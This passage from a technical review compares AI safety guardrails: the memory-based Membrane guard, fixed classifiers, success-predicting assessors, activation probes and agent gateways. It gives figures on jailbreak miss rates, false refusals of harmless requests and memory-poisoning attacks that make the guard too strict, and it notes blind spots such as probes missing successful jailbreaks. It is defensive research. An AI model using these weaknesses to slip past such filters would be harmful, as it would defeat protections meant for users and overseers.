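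The harmless HarmBench requests were also easy to judge. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample of 100 looked, and the average was 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Refusing 4% of such requests is a lot compared with the 0.1% of ordinary conversations that Anthropic's team allowed its classifiers to refuse. On harder sets by other researchers, the memory reduced false refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on the safe XSTest questions and from 56.9% to 33.5% on OR-Bench's hard set. Llama Guard 3 refused only 2.8% of the safe XSTest questions and 18.7% of the OR-Bench set, although it also blocked fewer of the plainly harmful requests in XSTest.

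The evidence for pairing harmful and harmless cases is stronger. Without any memory, the guard let through 52.8% of harmful HarmBench requests and refused 4.3% of harmless ones. A structured memory of attacks alone reduced misses to 15.5% but raised false refusals to 13.7%. When the entries also included what to allow and drew on the paired harmless requests, misses fell to 13.2% and false refusals to 3.7%.

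Membrane worked less well with some other models. It let through 85% of one HarmBench attack with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and refused 35% to 48% of the harmless agent tasks with a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Learning during service

The main comparison favours Membrane because its memory held examples of all six attack methods, while the fixed classifiers had not been trained on those examples. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they left one method out of the memory and then sent Membrane a stream of requests that used that method. Membrane had to classify each request before learning from it.

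| Average over six withheld attacks | Attacks let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, frozen memory | 23% | 3% |
| HarmBench, after learning | 13% | 5% |
| AgentHarm, frozen memory | 44% | 6% |
| AgentHarm, after learning | 20% | 14% |

Even with a frozen memory, Membrane let through fewer unfamiliar HarmBench attacks than the fixed classifiers in the first test. Learning reduced misses further, but false refusals rose for 11 of the 12 streams, so part of the gain came from Membrane becoming stricter.

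Learning from real traffic would be much harder. In the test, half of the requests were harmful, every attack came with a matching harmless request, and a reviewer model judged each result. A service with 0.1% harmful traffic would have to handle about 320,000 requests to receive as many attacks as one HarmBench stream contained. The reviewer would also have to recognise those attacks, because mistaking one for a harmless request could teach the guard to allow similar attacks.

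The team also compared memory with retraining by fine-tuning the Qwen guard on the same kind of examples, again leaving out one attack method at a time. On average, the retrained guard let through only 0.9% of the withheld HarmBench attacks, but it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests. By the bell-curve formula, its d was about 3.2, compared with 2.8 for Membrane after learning. The retrained guard may therefore have separated these requests better than Membrane did, but with too strict a threshold. A higher threshold might have given it the better balance, but the team reports only one setting.

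The retrained guards refused 52.5% of the safe questions in XSTest, because training on a small set of attacks had changed how they judged all requests. By contrast, a new memory entry affects only the requests that retrieve it, and a person can read it and delete it if it causes trouble.

### Bad entries and slow answers

Attackers can try to poison the memory with false cases. Choi and colleagues simulated this with a poisoning rate of 20%. Attackers who could only give the learning process false feedback raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10.8% to 15.4%. Those who could write entries directly into the memory raised it to 32.1%. Neither attack let many more harmful requests through. The miss rate never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for the clean memory.

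Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval brought false refusals back to 10.8%. A company could therefore let the guard learn automatically but limit the influence of each entry until someone has checked it. The team didn't test attackers who also know the guard's instructions and write entries to exploit the "allow" conditions.

Membrane is slow for a filter that has to finish before the main model starts. It took an average of 12.9 seconds per HarmBench request on the team's hardware, with two language model calls and about 6,900 tokens. Skipping the step that discards irrelevant entries cut the average to 2.3 seconds but raised the miss rate from 9.1% to 12.7%. If a cascade used a probe to send only 5.5% of traffic to Membrane, the same share that the probe in Anthropic's system sends on, the average delay would be about 0.7 seconds, but Membrane could catch only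 the attacks the probe sent it.

### Predicting whether a model will succeed

An assessor is a separate model that predicts, for one particular input, whether another model will succeed or fail. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the idea and proposed that every deployed AI system should have one. Developers usually reduce a model's test results to an average. An assessor instead learns from the individual results to estimate

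R̂(r | π, μ),

the probability of result r when a system with profile π faces situation μ.

A guard model can correctly allow a request that an assessor correctly predicts the main model will fail. For example, a question about yesterday's football results is harmless, but a model without web access will probably get it wrong. Developers could also train an assessor to predict safety instead of correctness, using records of when the main model gave harmful answers.

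In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) group assessors and moderation filters together. They distinguish predictors that run before the main model from those that also use its output. Judging a finished answer is easier, but predicting failure in advance saves the computation needed to produce it. In one example, an assessor rejected data-formatting tasks if it gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%.

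### The accuracy-rejection curve

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) is a benchmark that scores a language model together with the assessor that predicts its failures. Scoring the assessor alone would reward pairing it with a model that always fails, because that model is perfectly predictable.

The benchmark uses an accuracy-rejection curve. For each threshold t, the system rejects every request that the assessor gives a probability of success below t. The curve plots the main model's accuracy on the accepted requests against the share of requests rejected. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, where the system rejects nothing, and ends by convention at 100% accuracy, where it rejects everything.

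In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 requests correctly:

| Assessor's threshold | Accepted | Wrong answers among them | Error rate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 104 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 40 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 85% |

At a 5% error tolerance, the system can use the lowest threshold with an error rate of 5% or less, which here is 0.9. It can then accept 300 requests, or 30%, and rejects the other 700, including 515 that the model would have answered correctly. A perfect assessor could accept 842 requests, including all 800 that the model would answer correctly and 42 that it would get wrong.

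The share accepted depends on the main model as well as the assessor. If the main model were right 96% of the time, even an assessor that guessed at random could accept everything at this tolerance.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple assessors that used only the text of the question, making 492 pairs. They trained and tested the assessors on separate questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. In most pairs, the assessor ranked correct answers above incorrect ones little better than chance. The best pairs could accept many requests at a 20% error tolerance, but far fewer at 10% and 5%, and almost none at stricter tolerances. The best language model in the test was right only 75% of the time, so current models would probably do better even with the same assessors.

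The team then tried the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks it hadn't used for training. At each tolerance, the best pairs could accept fewer requests than the best pairs on MMLU-Pro, and they were different pairs. A company therefore can't assume that the best assessor on one kind of task will also be the best on another.

Assessors predict success and failure better when they have better descriptions of the questions. The assessor in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses ratings of what each question demands, such as knowledge or quantitative reasoning. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it predicted GPT-4o's successes with an area under the ROC curve of 82.6, where 50 is chance. An assessor based on text embeddings, like those in PredictaBoard, scored 39.8, so it tended to rank GPT-4o's failures above its successes. The expected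 calibration error was 5.8% for the assessor using demand ratings and 16.7% for the one using embeddings.

These studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the same method to work for safety tests, but their assessors already performed poorly at tolerances much looser than a safety filter would need.

### Predicting behaviour from activations

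An assessor can also use the main model's activations. Ashok and May's probes use them to predict what Llama 3.1 8B will do before it generates any text. If a probe's confidence is low, the system lets the model answer.

The probes could predict when the model would decline to answer an unanswerable question, as well as when it would refuse a malicious prompt. They made confident predictions on 15% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 44% in another, and over 90% of those predictions were right. On 27 text classification datasets, using the probe's prediction in place of written reasoning cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough, and the probes worked better on larger models.

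However, the probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can detect only what the model already represents clearly, so it would miss a wrong answer if the model had no internal sign of the error. An assessor that uses outside information, such as ratings of a question's difficulty, doesn't have this limit.

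Predicting a refusal is also different from recognising harm. A successful jailbreak makes the main model comply, so a probe that correctly predicts compliance gives no warning by itself. The prediction becomes useful when another classifier has flagged the same request as harmful.

### Joining enforcement and prediction

A company could combine the two ideas by using a boundary layer to block or allow requests and a separate assessor to estimate what the main model would do with them. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using assessors alongside existing filters to reject requests, send them to a more reliable system or bring in a person. But no published study appears to have tested a guardrail joined to an assessor of this kind, and the evidence for each comes from separate work.

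*RATION* (2026) uses records of past tasks to set limits on what an AI agent should need to do, such as how many times it may write or execute something. A language model matches each new request to a type of task and adds any explicit limits, such as the only permitted recipient of an email. A fixed program then checks every tool call against these limits and keeps a running total of the risk. The system uses the records to define normal behaviour, not to predict whether the agent will succeed.

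*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and outside resources, as a reference design meant to encourage further work. The gateway sends each action either to fixed rules or to a check that considers the context, depending on the action's type and risk. The component that manages the rules is isolated from the agents so they can't change the rules.

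The closest test is *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), which examines guardrails that use a world model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Giving these predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety.

The cost rule shows how an assessor could help in principle. Let h be the chance that the main model would give real help with a request if it is harmful. Letting the request through then has an expected cost of p · h · C_FN, so the rule for flagging becomes

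p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + h · C_FN).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm and the model would certainly help, the threshold is 0.1%, as before. If the assessor estimates only a 10% chance that the model would help, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the filter can allow more harmless requests.

Assessors do badly on unfamiliar inputs, such as new jailbreaks. If the model were certain to help with such requests but the assessor estimated a 10% chance, the filter would let them through with up to a 1% chance of being harmful, ten times the intended limit. A safer design would let the assessor tighten the filter but never relax it, although this would not reduce false alarms.

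The next table compares these approaches with a fixed classifier. The last column describes the untested combination.

| | Fixed classifier | Membrane | Assessor | Ashok and May's probe | Boundary layer plus assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Whether text breaks the policy | The same, using similar past cases, but as a verdict without a score | Whether the main model will succeed | What the main model will do, such as refuse | Policy violations and the main model's likely behaviour |
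| How the threshold is set | Usually from false positives on harmless traffic | No adjustable threshold | From an error tolerance on the accuracy-rejection curve | So that at least 90% of confident predictions are right | Separately for each part, or by the cost rule |
| How it is updated | Retraining or a new threshold | Adding, editing or deleting entries | Retraining on new test results | Retraining on new activations | Separately for each part |
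| Drift it resists | A new main model, if it checks only prompts | New attacks, if a reviewer recognises some of them | Unfamiliar tasks, to some extent, if it uses demand ratings | Some change in the questions | Unknown |
| Drift it adds | Goes out of date as attacks and policies change | Bad entries can make it too strict | Goes stale when the main model changes | The same, because the activations change | The assessor can go stale while the filter stays the same |
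| Running cost | From almost nothing for a probe to a second language model | Two language model calls per request | Low for the simple assessors tested | Very low once the main model has processed the prompt | The cost of both parts |
| Strength of evidence | Benchmarks, attack campaigns and some live traffic | One study by its developers | Several benchmark studies of correctness, not safety | One study, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model | No direct test |
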